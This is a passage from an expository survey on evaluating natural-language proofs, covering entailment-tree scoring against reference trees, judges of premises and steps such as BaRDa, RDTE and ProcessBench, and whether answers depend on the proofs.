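A Lean proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT-6 "translated" an incorrect English proof into a correct Lean proof. If the Lean version states the theorem correctly, it shows that the theorem is true, but not that the English argument works. Checking a question-answering system's proof is usually meant to test the English argument.

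Still, mathematicians have a great advantage in Mathlib, a library of definitions that human experts have checked. An expert can compare a Lean statement with the theorem in a paper because both rely on agreed definitions. This is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions. Xena reports that the Lean statement of one famous classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Everyday terms such as "coating", "made of" and "stick to" have no agreed definitions, so the model has to choose a meaning each time it translates a sentence.

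## Scoring a proof against a human-written one

Everyday English lacks the agreed definitions that let a program check a mathematical proof, so many researchers who build entailment trees score each generated tree by comparing it with a reference tree that a person wrote for the same question. This method is easy to apply and repeatable, but it treats the reference tree as the only good proof.

### How the scoring works

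Dalvi and colleagues devised the procedure that later EntailmentBank papers also use. The leaves are easy to compare because every supplied sentence has a number. Intermediate conclusions are harder, since the model writes them in its own words and may reach them in a different order. The scoring program therefore starts by pairing each generated conclusion with one in the reference. It ignores the wording and looks only at the leaves beneath each conclusion. If *A* and *B* are two sets of leaves, their overlap (known as Jaccard similarity) is

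overlap = (number of leaves in both *A* and *B*) / (number of leaves in *A* or *B* or both)

Suppose a generated conclusion rests on sentences 1, 2 and 3. Its overlap is 2/3 with a reference conclusion that rests on sentences 1 and 2, and 3/4 with one that rests on sentences 1 to 4. The program pairs it with the second because that overlap is higher. If a generated conclusion shares no supporting sentences with any reference conclusion, the program pairs it with a blank conclusion and counts it as wrong.

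The program then gives four scores:

- **Leaves:** whether the tree uses the same supplied sentences as the reference.
- **Steps:** whether each step has exactly the same inputs as the matching step in the reference, with paired conclusions counting as the same input.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** whether each one is close enough in meaning to its partner.
- **Overall:** 1 if everything above matches perfectly, and 0 otherwise.

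The scores for leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For leaves, precision is the share of the generated tree's leaves that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's leaves that are in the generated tree. If a generated tree has four leaves and three of them are among the reference's five, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

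To compare meanings, the program uses BLEURT, a neural network that scores how similar two sentences are. A score above 0.28 counts as a match. Dalvi and colleagues chose this threshold using pairs that people had labelled, and report that BLEURT accepted 88% of the conclusions people considered correct (its sensitivity) and rejected 80% of those people considered wrong (its specificity). This part of the score can therefore be too generous as well as too harsh.

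### A valid tree that scores zero for its steps

Dalvi and colleagues give a simple case where the procedure fails. The reference draws the hypothesis from three sentences at once:

`sent1 & sent2 & sent3 -> hypot`

The model combines two of them first and then adds the third:

`sent1 & sent2 -> int1; int1 & sent3 -> hypot`

For example, the three sentences could be "a nail is made of iron", "iron is magnetic" and "a magnet will stick to magnetic things". The model first derives that a nail is magnetic, and then that a magnet will stick to a nail. Both trees are valid, and the model's is arguably easier to follow. Its leaves score 100%, but its steps score 0% because neither has the same inputs as the reference's only step. The overall score is therefore also 0.

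The same thing happens in larger trees. One question asks which property of a chocolate bar changes when it melts in the sun. The model's tree and the reference have identical leaves, including the facts that solids have a definite shape and liquids a variable one, but they group these facts differently. The model's tree is valid, yet it again scores 0% for its steps.

Scoring proofs against human-written ones puts some designs at a disadvantage. MetGen allows at most two premises per step, so it could match at most 74% of the test references. Yet *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (2022), which describes another system with this limit, reports from a preliminary check that a series of two-premise steps could express the reasoning in the references' larger steps.

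### EntailmentWriter's scores and a check by hand

Dalvi and colleagues tested EntailmentWriter on three tasks that differ in which sentences the model can use. The table gives the results for the largest version, in percent:

| Available sentences | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediate conclusions (F1) | Fully correct trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: only the reference's leaves | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
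| Task 2: those leaves and some irrelevant sentences | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| Task 3: the whole collection of facts | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

Task 3 partly tested search. The collection was too long for the model's input, so a separate program picked 25 sentences for each question. On average, it found only 66.1% of the sentences in the reference, and a tree missing any of them can't be fully correct.

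In Task 2, the model fully matched 87 of the 340 reference trees, and 69 of those had a single step. It matched only 3 of the 169 references with three or more steps. The model may have rarely written a good long proof, but a long proof can also be arranged in more ways, so even a good one is less likely to match the reference. The automatic score can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

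Dalvi and colleagues had people judge a random sample of 50 trees from Task 1. The judges accepted 58% as fully correct, compared with about 36% for the automatic score. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 44% to 72%. The automatic score was clearly too low, but by an uncertain amount.

Another sample contained 50 trees that did not match their references. About a quarter were valid, about half had missing or incorrect leaves, and about a fifth had the right leaves but invalid steps. One tree was supposed to prove that a person can't see someone in a dark room. The model instead concluded that the person outside *can* see the person inside, from the facts that one is in the room and the other is looking into it.

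### How far apart automatic and expert scores can be

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on a larger scale in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, using about 4,400 science questions from WorldTree. Each question has one reference explanation, a list of about six facts with no steps connecting them.

The researchers first asked how many other facts could have been in the explanation. Language models shortlisted about 29 facts per question, and two experienced science teachers rated each fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core). The teachers agreed that 98.5% of the reference facts were relevant. They also found about 18 more relevant facts per question, three times as many as in the reference. This count is generous, because it includes optional details and the researchers rounded average ratings up, but the teachers rated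 about ten of the 18 as important or core.

Jansen and colleagues then took three systems that each gave explanations of about eight facts, and compared automatic scores with human judgements on 50 questions. They used two measures:

- **Relevance** is the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question. The automatic version counts the facts that the teachers had rated above 0. For the human version, people also judged the facts that had not been on the teachers' shortlists.
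- **Completeness** is whether the facts lead from the question to the answer. The automatic version requires every reference fact that the teachers had rated important or core. The human version requires only that an expert sees no significant gap.

The results, in percent, were:

| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, human | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
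| Writes facts as text | 53 | 82 | 10 | 44 |
| Ranks stored facts and returns the top eight | 72 | 93 | 36 | 72 |
| Fills in patterns for common kinds of explanation | 74 | 79 | 21 | 44 |

The human completeness scores were at least twice the automatic ones. The undercount also differed between systems, so researchers could not rely on the automatic scores to rank them. By those scores, the pattern-based system gave complete explanations twice as often as the text-writing one, but the experts found no difference between them.

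One question asks what will probably happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One system's explanation was that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation, along with definitions of erosion and of clearing a forest. This is a good explanation, but it shares no facts with the reference, so the automatic evaluation rated it neither relevant nor complete.

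The human judgements may be somewhat lenient. A person reading a list of facts can supply missing links without noticing, so some lists that looked complete might not form a valid tree. One of the researchers also made the initial completeness judgements, although a teacher agreed with 89% of them. The gap of 23 to 36 points therefore doesn't carry over directly to entailment trees, but it's similar to the one Dalvi and colleagues found.

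### When a reference tree is useful

To make automatic scoring possible, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the reference, apart from reorderings, was the only valid tree a model could build. They acknowledged that this was an approximation. It is most reasonable in Tasks 1 and 2, where the model has few sentences to choose from. Yang and colleagues point out that different valid trees often have the same leaves, so the assumption distorts the leaf score less than the other scores. In Tasks 1 and 2, the leaf score is a fair test of whether a system can pick out the relevant facts.

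For Task 3, Dalvi and colleagues removed sentences similar to the reference proof's leaves from the collection, so that a model couldn't build the same proof from near-copies. A model could still use a different argument, since the facts about deforestation are not paraphrases of the facts about plant roots, and both sets come from WorldTree.

References work best for synthetic logic problems such as ProofWriter's, where the templates make it easy to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. A puzzle can still have more than one proof. If Bob is kind because he is young and round, and also because he is quiet, a reference that uses one reason will not match a proof that uses the other. But a program can check the unmatched proof against the puzzle's rules, which it can't do for the soil erosion explanation.

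A human-written proof is least useful for scoring when a system writes its own premises, as Entailer does, because there are no numbered sentences to match. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of EntailmentWriter to write its own premises, they had to read a sample of its proof trees to score them. They judged about 35% valid and informative. About a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly repeated the question and answer. EntailmentBank also has no human-written proofs of wrong answers to compare with a system's.

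One remedy is to collect several references and score the proof against the closest one. Jansen and colleagues describe two datasets with more than one explanation per question, R4C with three and eQASC with an average of 2.6. Most of these explanations combine only two or three facts, and they doubt that anyone could list the alternatives for longer ones. Another remedy is to give partial credit. *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs* (2024) includes a score for the overall similarity between the graphs of the generated and human-written proofs, but a valid proof with a different structure still loses marks.

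### Scores since 2021

The highest EntailmentBank scores published in 2025 or 2026 appear to be those of NLDR, from Shi, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Logic at the Core*. They trained a T5 model by reinforcement learning and based the reward for each step on natural logic, which compares phrases directly instead of translating sentences into formulas. For example, "sunflower" entails "flower". The table gives the percentage of fully correct trees for NLDR, for SEER (the best earlier system in their comparison) and for a version of EntailmentWriter that used the same size of T5 model:

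| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (2021) | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| SEER (2024) | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |
| NLDR (2025) | 42.6 | 36.5 | 13.2 |

The progress since 2021 is probably real, especially when the input includes irrelevant sentences. But the score rejects so many valid trees that the small differences between recent systems mean little. NLDR's lead over SEER on Task 3 is one tree out of 340. NLDR's 42.6% on Task 1 is also lower than the 58% of the largest EntailmentWriter's proofs that people judged valid in 2021, so the score is a poor measure of the share of valid proofs.

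The scores may also favour systems trained on EntailmentBank. Shi and colleagues list Task 3 scores of 10.5–11.0% for GPT-4, a 2023 model, prompted in three ways. A fine-tuned model has seen many trees by the same annotators and can learn how finely they divide their steps, while a prompted model has to infer this from its prompt. Gupta's *From Sentences to Proof Trees* (2026) likewise found that a fine-tuned language model beat every prompting strategy on EntailmentBank. That advantage could come partly from better reasoning and partly from closer imitation of the annotators.

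Other recent papers use EntailmentBank without comparing a system's proof tree to the human-written one. *Bonsai* (2025) reports only whether a system's answers are right. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) had three experts rate 150 EntailmentBank examples for qualities such as logical progression, clarity and redundancy, and used their ratings to test a new scoring method.

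A judge can also use the reference as a guide rather than a template. In *LlamaV-o1* (2025), which is about reasoning over images, GPT-4o compares each chain of reasoning with a reference and rates its steps from 1 to 10. The human graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) saw a reference solution and the official marking scheme beside each proof. A grader can then give credit for a different valid argument, but only if they recognise that it is valid. Judging without a reference can be risky if the judge is a language model. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), models asked directly to judge clinical reasoning had a specificity of only 0.04–0.41, meaning they accepted most of the faulty reasoning.

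## Judging premises and steps separately

A judge who examines the proof itself doesn't need a reference tree. The judge asks whether each premise is true and whether each conclusion follows, and a proof can do well on one question and badly on the other. The two questions are hard to keep apart because a true conclusion makes a bad argument look better. This tendency is called belief bias, and language models show it too.

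### Crossing true and false facts with good and bad reasoning

Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023), in *BARDA*, built a dataset to measure the two abilities separately. BaRDa contains 3,000 one-step arguments, usually with two premises each. Each of their 9,000 statements has a label for whether it is true in the real world, and each step has a label for whether it is valid. This gives four kinds of step. In these examples from the paper, the conclusion is always that armor conducts electricity:

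| Statements | Step | Premises | Steps of this kind | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Valid | Armor is made of metal. Metal conducts electricity. | 1,178 | 92.1% |
| All true | Invalid | Armor is made of metal. Metal conducts heat. | 541 | 42.1% |
| At least one false | Valid | Armor is made of wood. Wood conducts electricity. | 609 | 75.2% |
| At least one false | Invalid | Armor is made of wood. Wood conducts heat. | 672 | 90.0% |

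The conclusion counts as one of the statements, so a step with true premises and a false conclusion belongs in one of the bottom two rows.

Clark and colleagues took 500 of the 3,000 steps from the tops of EntailmentBank's trees and treated them as valid. Another 1,000 came from Entailer's proofs of wrong answers, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Three crowdworkers judged each machine-written statement and step, and the researchers kept those with the most agreement. The second row is the most useful addition because Entailer's training data had almost no bad arguments for true conclusions.

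GPT-4, the newest of the four models tested, labelled 87.1% of the statements and 79.2% of the steps correctly. Always answering "true" would score 74.2% on the statements, and always answering "valid" would score 59.6% on the steps, 1,787 of which are valid. GPT-4 was about halfway between these baselines and a perfect score on both tasks.

The last column shows that GPT-4 rejected 90.0% of invalid steps when at least one statement was false, but only 42.1% when all the statements were true, so it accepted most of the invalid steps in the second group. It also rejected a quarter of the valid steps that contained a false statement, compared with 8% of those with only true statements. The prompt instructed it to imagine a world in which the given facts were true, but its verdicts evidently still depended partly on whether the statements were actually true.

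The comparison between the two kinds of invalid step is imperfect. Entailer's proofs of wrong answers all have false conclusions and EntailmentBank's steps all count as valid, so GPT-3 must have written every step in the second row, and its mistakes may simply have been harder to spot. Some labels are also doubtful, such as the one that counts "If you lose weight, you will be happier" as true. Still, the gap is very large, and it especially matters for a proof system because GPT-4 usually missed a bad step when the answer and all the premises were true, which is when a user is most likely to trust a proof.

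Clark and colleagues suggest that the two scores indirectly measure truthfulness and honesty as Evans and colleagues define them. They reason that if a system really believes something, it should also accept what follows from it. The link to honesty is weak, because a model could judge every step correctly and still assert things it labels false.

### A model that says yes to everything

Clark and colleagues also measured consistency, using the violation rate described earlier but counting only steps that the model itself accepted as valid. Curie, a small version of GPT-3, was the most consistent of their four models at 98.1%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-4.

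Curie was also the least accurate at judging both facts and steps. Its 74.1% on the statements is slightly below the score for answering "true" every time. It accepted the premises and the step in 2,649 of the 3,000 arguments, and in 2,598 of those it also accepted the conclusion. The premises, step and conclusion were all correct in only 1,178 arguments. One of the flawed arguments was "galaxies are celestial bodies and stars are celestial bodies, so galaxies have stars."

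A model that accepts everything would have a violation rate of zero, and curie accepted nearly everything. GPT-4 accepted both the premises and the step in 1,344 arguments, so its lower rate is better evidence of consistency.

### RDTE: scoring four qualities on a scale

A yes/no label also gives no guidance on a step that is nearly good enough. Weir and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), the dataset for which they developed their five-point scales. They took three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument, where Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair had proposed them in 1977, and added redundancy as a fourth:

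- Relevance: does the truth of this premise make a difference to the conclusion?
- Acceptability: is the premise worthy of acceptance? For science questions, annotators score whether it is factually correct.
- Redundancy: does the premise add anything to the other premises? A score of 5 means that it is entirely new information.
- Sufficiency: do the premises together supply everything needed to make the conclusion reasonable to believe?

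Annotators give the first three scores to each premise and the last to the whole step. Relevance and redundancy are easy to confuse. If the conclusion is that a suit of armor conducts electricity, "armor is made of metal" and "armor is made of steel, which is a metal" are both relevant. But once a step includes the second premise, the first is redundant.

A step passes if its sufficiency score is 4 or 5, and many of the scoring rules set a maximum. A step can score at most 2 if it contains a logical error or if a premise essentially restates the conclusion, which would exclude the near-tautologies that Entailer sometimes produced. If a step leaves something out, it can score at most 4 if a ten-year-old would use the question to work out the missing part, and at most 3 otherwise.

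One of the annotated examples asks which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion does, which is correct, and the premises received these scores:

| Premise | Factually correct | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
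| The Grand Canyon is a landscape. | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The step got 2 for sufficiency. Every premise is true, but none of them connects erosion with getting wider. Deposition, one of the wrong options, can also change a landscape, so the argument would support it equally well. The annotators also marked the step down for its third premise, because removing that premise makes little difference. They wrote the rules themselves but sometimes blurred the categories. Their note calls this premise redundant, yet they gave it full marks for redundancy and took the points off its relevance.

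Two annotators agreed on 79% of RDTE's steps, compared with 70% of Entailer's and 61% of the GPT-3 steps that supplied part of BaRDa. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the researchers who labelled RDTE worked through several examples together before they started.

The 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote roughly 1,000 steps, and only 27% passed. About half of the steps had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. Among the science steps, 28% had a false premise. Some steps argued for wrong answers and should have failed, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well the models prove true answers.

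### How well classifiers apply the standard

A search may consider hundreds of steps for one question, so a program has to do the judging. Weir and colleagues tested several classifiers against their labels. Precision is the share of the steps a classifier accepts that the annotators had passed, and recall is the share of the passed steps that it accepts. They combined the two with a measure that gives more weight to precision:

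F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Their best classifier for science had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.57:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × 0.68 × 0.57 / (0.17 + 0.57) = 0.4845 / 0.74 = 0.655

If the precision had been 0.57 and the recall 0.68, the result would have been 0.589. Favouring precision makes sense in a backward search, where accepting a bad step can waste time on a useless branch or put a bad argument in the finished proof. If the classifier rejects a good step, the search can often find another.

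The table gives the main results, in percent:

| Classifier | Precision, science | Recall, science | F₀.₅, science | F₀.₅, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, after learning from GPT-4's verdicts | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric and worked examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| Entailer's step scorer | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with BaRDa's prompts | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| RoBERTa, as NELLIE used it | 33 | 76 | 37 | 36 |

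RoBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-4, learned to judge steps from about 18,000 of GPT-4's verdicts on science steps and a similar number on HotpotQA steps. It then scored higher than GPT-4 because it was stricter. It rejected 43% of the good science steps, and about a third of the science steps it accepted were still bad.

With the same prompts, GPT-4 scored 83 on BaRDa and 44 on RDTE's science steps. Part of the difference comes from the mix of examples, because precision falls when good steps are rarer. About 60% of BaRDa's steps are good. If only 27% had been good, and GPT-4 had still accepted the same share of the good steps and the same share of the bad ones, its score would have been about 58. The rest of the drop probably reflects RDTE's stricter standard and harder cases. BaRDa leaves out steps that people disagreed about, while RDTE includes whatever a search produces.

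### Does a stricter rubric measure the right thing?

Two people who follow the same detailed list tend to agree even where the list is arbitrary. Weir and colleagues report that the vast majority of their own disagreements were slips, such as overlooking a condition, so the higher agreement partly shows that the annotators could follow instructions. Some of the conditions matter more to the search program than to a reader. Weir and colleagues penalise redundant premises because proving the same thing twice wastes the search's limited resources, but a reader may not mind a redundant premise and may even find it helpful. The study didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see proofs that pass.

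Weir and colleagues' rubric defines a valid step as a good argument for believing its conclusion, which gives annotators a common standard. Annotators who only have to decide whether the reasoning goes wrong somewhere each set their own threshold between strict deduction and fallible common sense, so their labels reflect different standards. Weir and colleagues wrote separate conditions for science and HotpotQA, and they expect other subjects to need careful thought too. They also found that training on labels based on the rubric improved TREEWISE's answers and proofs.

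The objection seems right about redundancy but not about relevance and sufficiency. Someone who wants to know why the Grand Canyon is so wide learns nothing from the argument about landscapes, even if they would accept it. The rubric would be more convincing if people who saw only the proofs that passed it were better at spotting wrong answers.

### Three ways to combine the scores

A judge of single steps returns several scores, and a system still has to turn them into one score for the proof. Entailer multiplies them, NLProofS and NELLIE use the lowest, and FAME averages its step scores. With these invented step scores, each rule prefers a different proof:

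| Proof | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five steps at 0.90 | 0.59 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B | Two steps at 0.80 | **0.64** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | Five steps at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.91** |

If each score is the probability that its step is valid, the whole proof can't be more likely to be valid than its weakest step, so the minimum score is the most optimistic estimate. It is correct only if the weakest step fails whenever any other step does. The product of the scores is correct if the steps fail independently. In the worst case, no two steps fail together, and the probability that the proof is valid is 1 minus the sum of the steps' chances of failing.

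For proof C, this means the true probability is between 0.45 and 0.50. The average of 0.91 is outside this range, and choosing C would be a mistake. The choice between A and B is less clear because A's probability is between 0.50 and 0.90 and B's is between 0.60 and 0.80. Which proof is better depends on how the errors are related, and that can't be determined from the scores.

The minimum is also the natural choice when scores aren't probabilities, because multiplying ratings such as "mostly correct" would have no clear meaning. Weir and colleagues have GPT-4 rate each step of a finished tree using the RDTE rubric and take the lowest rating as the tree's score.

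Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, apply the same reasoning to training. They wanted a model that scores each step, but for training they had only solutions marked by whether the final answer was right. Averaging the step scores spreads the blame for a wrong answer over every step, including the good ones. But when they used only the worst score, the model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where it could see the whole solution. Their compromise is a weighted average of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, where *pₜ* is the estimated probability that an error has occurred by step *t*:

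weight of step *t* = e^(*pₜ*/α) / (the sum of e^(*pⱼ*/α) over all steps *j*)

A small α puts nearly all the weight on the worst score, and a large one gives an ordinary average. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and an α of 0.2, the solution's estimated chance of containing an error is 0.87, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary average.

### Finding the first bad step in mathematics

Jia and colleagues' method treats a solution with the right answer as free of errors. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found in *ProcessBench* that this is often false for hard problems. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a bad step for grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources.

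ProcessBench consists of 3,400 such solutions. For each, a model has to identify the earliest bad step or report that there is none. If *a* is the percentage of flawed solutions that it gets right and *b* the percentage of sound ones, its score is

F1 = 2 × *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that never finds an error judges every sound solution correctly but still scores 0, a safeguard the consistency measure lacked. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9.

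The test stops at the earliest error because it is unclear how to mark the steps after it. If a step calculates that *x* is 2 when it should be 3, the later algebra may be valid but use the wrong number. Entailment trees avoid this problem because each step names its premises, so a judge can mark a later step as valid and one of its premises as false, as in BaRDa's third row.

Finding the first error in a solution is usually harder than labelling single steps. On artificial logic problems in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1, labelled 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of solutions. The paper treats these as different skills, but errors compounding across steps could explain the drop. If a model has an independent 94.1% chance of labelling each step correctly, it labels three in a row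 correctly 83% of the time.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short answer to check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The weaker judges marked nearly every step correct, much as curie had.

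The form of the request also mattered. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and used the first "incorrect" verdict, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but some weaker models did worse. These results support judging each step, as proof systems do, at least for strong models.

By mid-2026, models differed in the kind of mistake they made when judging proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Nearly all its wrong rejections came from being too strict, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

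Models could also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. When GPT-5.5 had to give a sound explanation as well, its success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. No model scored above 65.1 on this stricter measure, which, like ProcessBench's, balances valid and invalid proofs. Checking only the verdicts therefore misses a weakness that models judging proofs share with models answering questions.

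Kong and colleagues also object to marking only the first error, because the first error in a long proof may be a trivial notation mistake while a later one invalidates the argument. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. RDTE's scale makes a similar distinction for single steps, since a step with a small gap can still pass with a score of 4, but a score of 3 fails.

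They then trained a smaller judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and on proofs repaired with the experts' suggestions. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs held out from training, the judge scored 82.1 for its verdicts, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Requiring unanimity raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid ones it accepted by only two points. Pandit and colleagues had found that taking a majority vote of several quick judgements barely helped. The two results are compatible because a subtle flaw noticed by only one run in eight would be outvoted under majority voting but would be enough to reject the proof under a unanimity rule.

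### How far this carries over to other subjects

Most tests of this kind use mathematics, though *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, lists an earlier one on logic and another covering seven subjects, including medicine and biology. The most useful recent comparison is from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*. They collected 3,595 model-written solutions to science and logic questions, had people mark the first bad step, and tested the same judges on these and on ProcessBench. The first three models in the table reasoned at length before answering:

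| Judge | ProcessBench | Science and logic, average | Deductive logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

The three general models lost 20 to 24 points outside mathematics. The specialised model lost 41, although its mathematics score was only slightly lower than theirs. A good score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge steps in other subjects, especially if its training covered only mathematics.

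Deductive logic was the hardest area for Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 and the second hardest for GPT-5.5, after reasoning by analogy. This is surprising because the deductive problems need no outside knowledge. The length of the solutions may be part of the reason. Deductive solutions averaged 21 steps, compared with about 14 for the whole set, so a judge had more chances to object to a good step or overlook a bad one.

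Sun and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, which allows a rough comparison between judging premises and judging steps. A "knowledge" error is a false claim brought in from outside the problem, and a "logical" error is a conclusion that doesn't follow. Without long reasoning, the four best general models found the first error in about 47% of the solutions where it was a knowledge error and 45% where it was a logical error, so neither type was clearly easier to find. GPT-5.5 again tended to be too strict. In 42% of the flawed solutions, it objected to a sound step before reaching the real error, and in 18% it missed the error.

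The gap between subjects may come from differences between the benchmarks rather than the subjects, since ProcessBench and LSR-Ben have different annotators and their solutions were written by different models. In *MPBench* (2025), which uses questions with images, models were generally worse at finding errors in mathematics than in science or common sense. The difficulty of the particular questions probably matters at least as much as the subject.

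A step in an entailment tree should be easier to judge than most of these because it has two or three stated premises and one conclusion. In ordinary reasoning text, the judge has to work out which earlier statements each step relies on. GPT-4's 42.1% on bad arguments from true facts dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better. But in the 2026 results, one strong model accepted most invalid proofs and another often rejected sound steps. Anyone building a proof system therefore needs to measure both kinds of mistake on the system's own subject before using any model as the judge.

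## Whether the answer depends on the proof

A proof can have true premises and valid steps even if the system didn't use it to reach its answer. Researchers test whether the system used it by changing the supplied facts, the written reasoning or the question, and checking whether the answer changes too. They can't assume that the answer depends on the proof, because the systems that answer most accurately don't always write the best proofs.

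### Better answers, worse proofs

In the harder of their two EntailmentBank tests, Creswell and Shanahan gave each system irrelevant facts as well as the necessary ones. The table shows how often each system answered correctly and how often its proof included an invented fact, meaning one that was not in the input (in percent):

| System | Correct answers | Problems with invented facts |
|---|---|---|
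| Single model that writes a proof, then an answer | 7.8 | 60 |
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 35.0 | 0 |
| Single model, no search | 60.3 | 23 |
| Single model, with search | 76.2 | 40 |
| Separate selection and inference, no search | 55.9 | 0 |
| Separate selection and inference, with search | 72.9 | 0 |

The most accurate system invented facts in 40% of problems. Creswell and Shanahan's system, which selects facts by label, was 3.3 percentage points less accurate but almost never invented facts. Only the single model that writes its own answer after the proof invented facts more often than the most accurate system, and it was right 7.8% of the time.

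Search raised the single model's accuracy by 16 points but also nearly doubled how often it invented facts. The value model that guides the search probably couldn't detect invented facts, because the bad steps in its training examples contained only wrong facts from the supplied list, never invented ones.

An invented fact can still be true, and some of these proofs may have been good arguments. But someone who had checked the supplied facts would also have to check the invented ones.

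Weir and colleagues compared TREEWISE with two simpler systems. The one-pass system retrieves some facts and writes a whole tree at once, while the stepwise system retrieves facts and writes one step at a time. Both write five trees for each answer option and choose the option with the highest-scoring tree. The researchers ran all three systems with ordinary judges of proof quality and again with judges trained on the RDTE rubric. GPT-4 then scored the finished trees, rating each tree by its weakest step:

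| System and questions | Correct answers (%), ordinary judges | Correct answers (%), RDTE-trained | Proof score, ordinary judges | Proof score, RDTE-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREEWISE, EntailmentBank | 72.8 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| One-pass, EntailmentBank | 68.7 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Stepwise, EntailmentBank | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| TREEWISE, HotpotQA | 46.1 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
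| One-pass, HotpotQA | 43.0 | 48.5 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Stepwise, HotpotQA | 49.4 | 47.5 | 58.6 | 58.8 |

The EntailmentBank rows use WorldTree as the source of facts. With the RDTE-trained judges, the one-pass system answered more accurately than the stepwise one (68.7 to 66.4) but had a lower proof score (66.4 to 69.5). The accuracy gap is only about eight questions out of 340, but the same pattern held with the ordinary judges, and with both kinds of judge when the systems used Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, the RDTE-trained judges raised the stepwise system's proof score very slightly, while its accuracy fell by almost two points.

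In all these systems, the answer depends on the trees, since the best-scoring tree decides it. This doesn't guarantee that the trees are good, because if the judge gives high scores to bad trees, those trees will determine the answers.

The new judges improved both measures for TREEWISE itself, but the higher proof score is weak evidence because GPT-4 both supplied the judges' training labels and scored the finished trees. If the judges had picked up GPT-4's biases, they would select trees that GPT-4 scored highly, whether or not people found them any better. GPT-4's ratings also matched human ratings only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for science steps and 0.44 for HotpotQA, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

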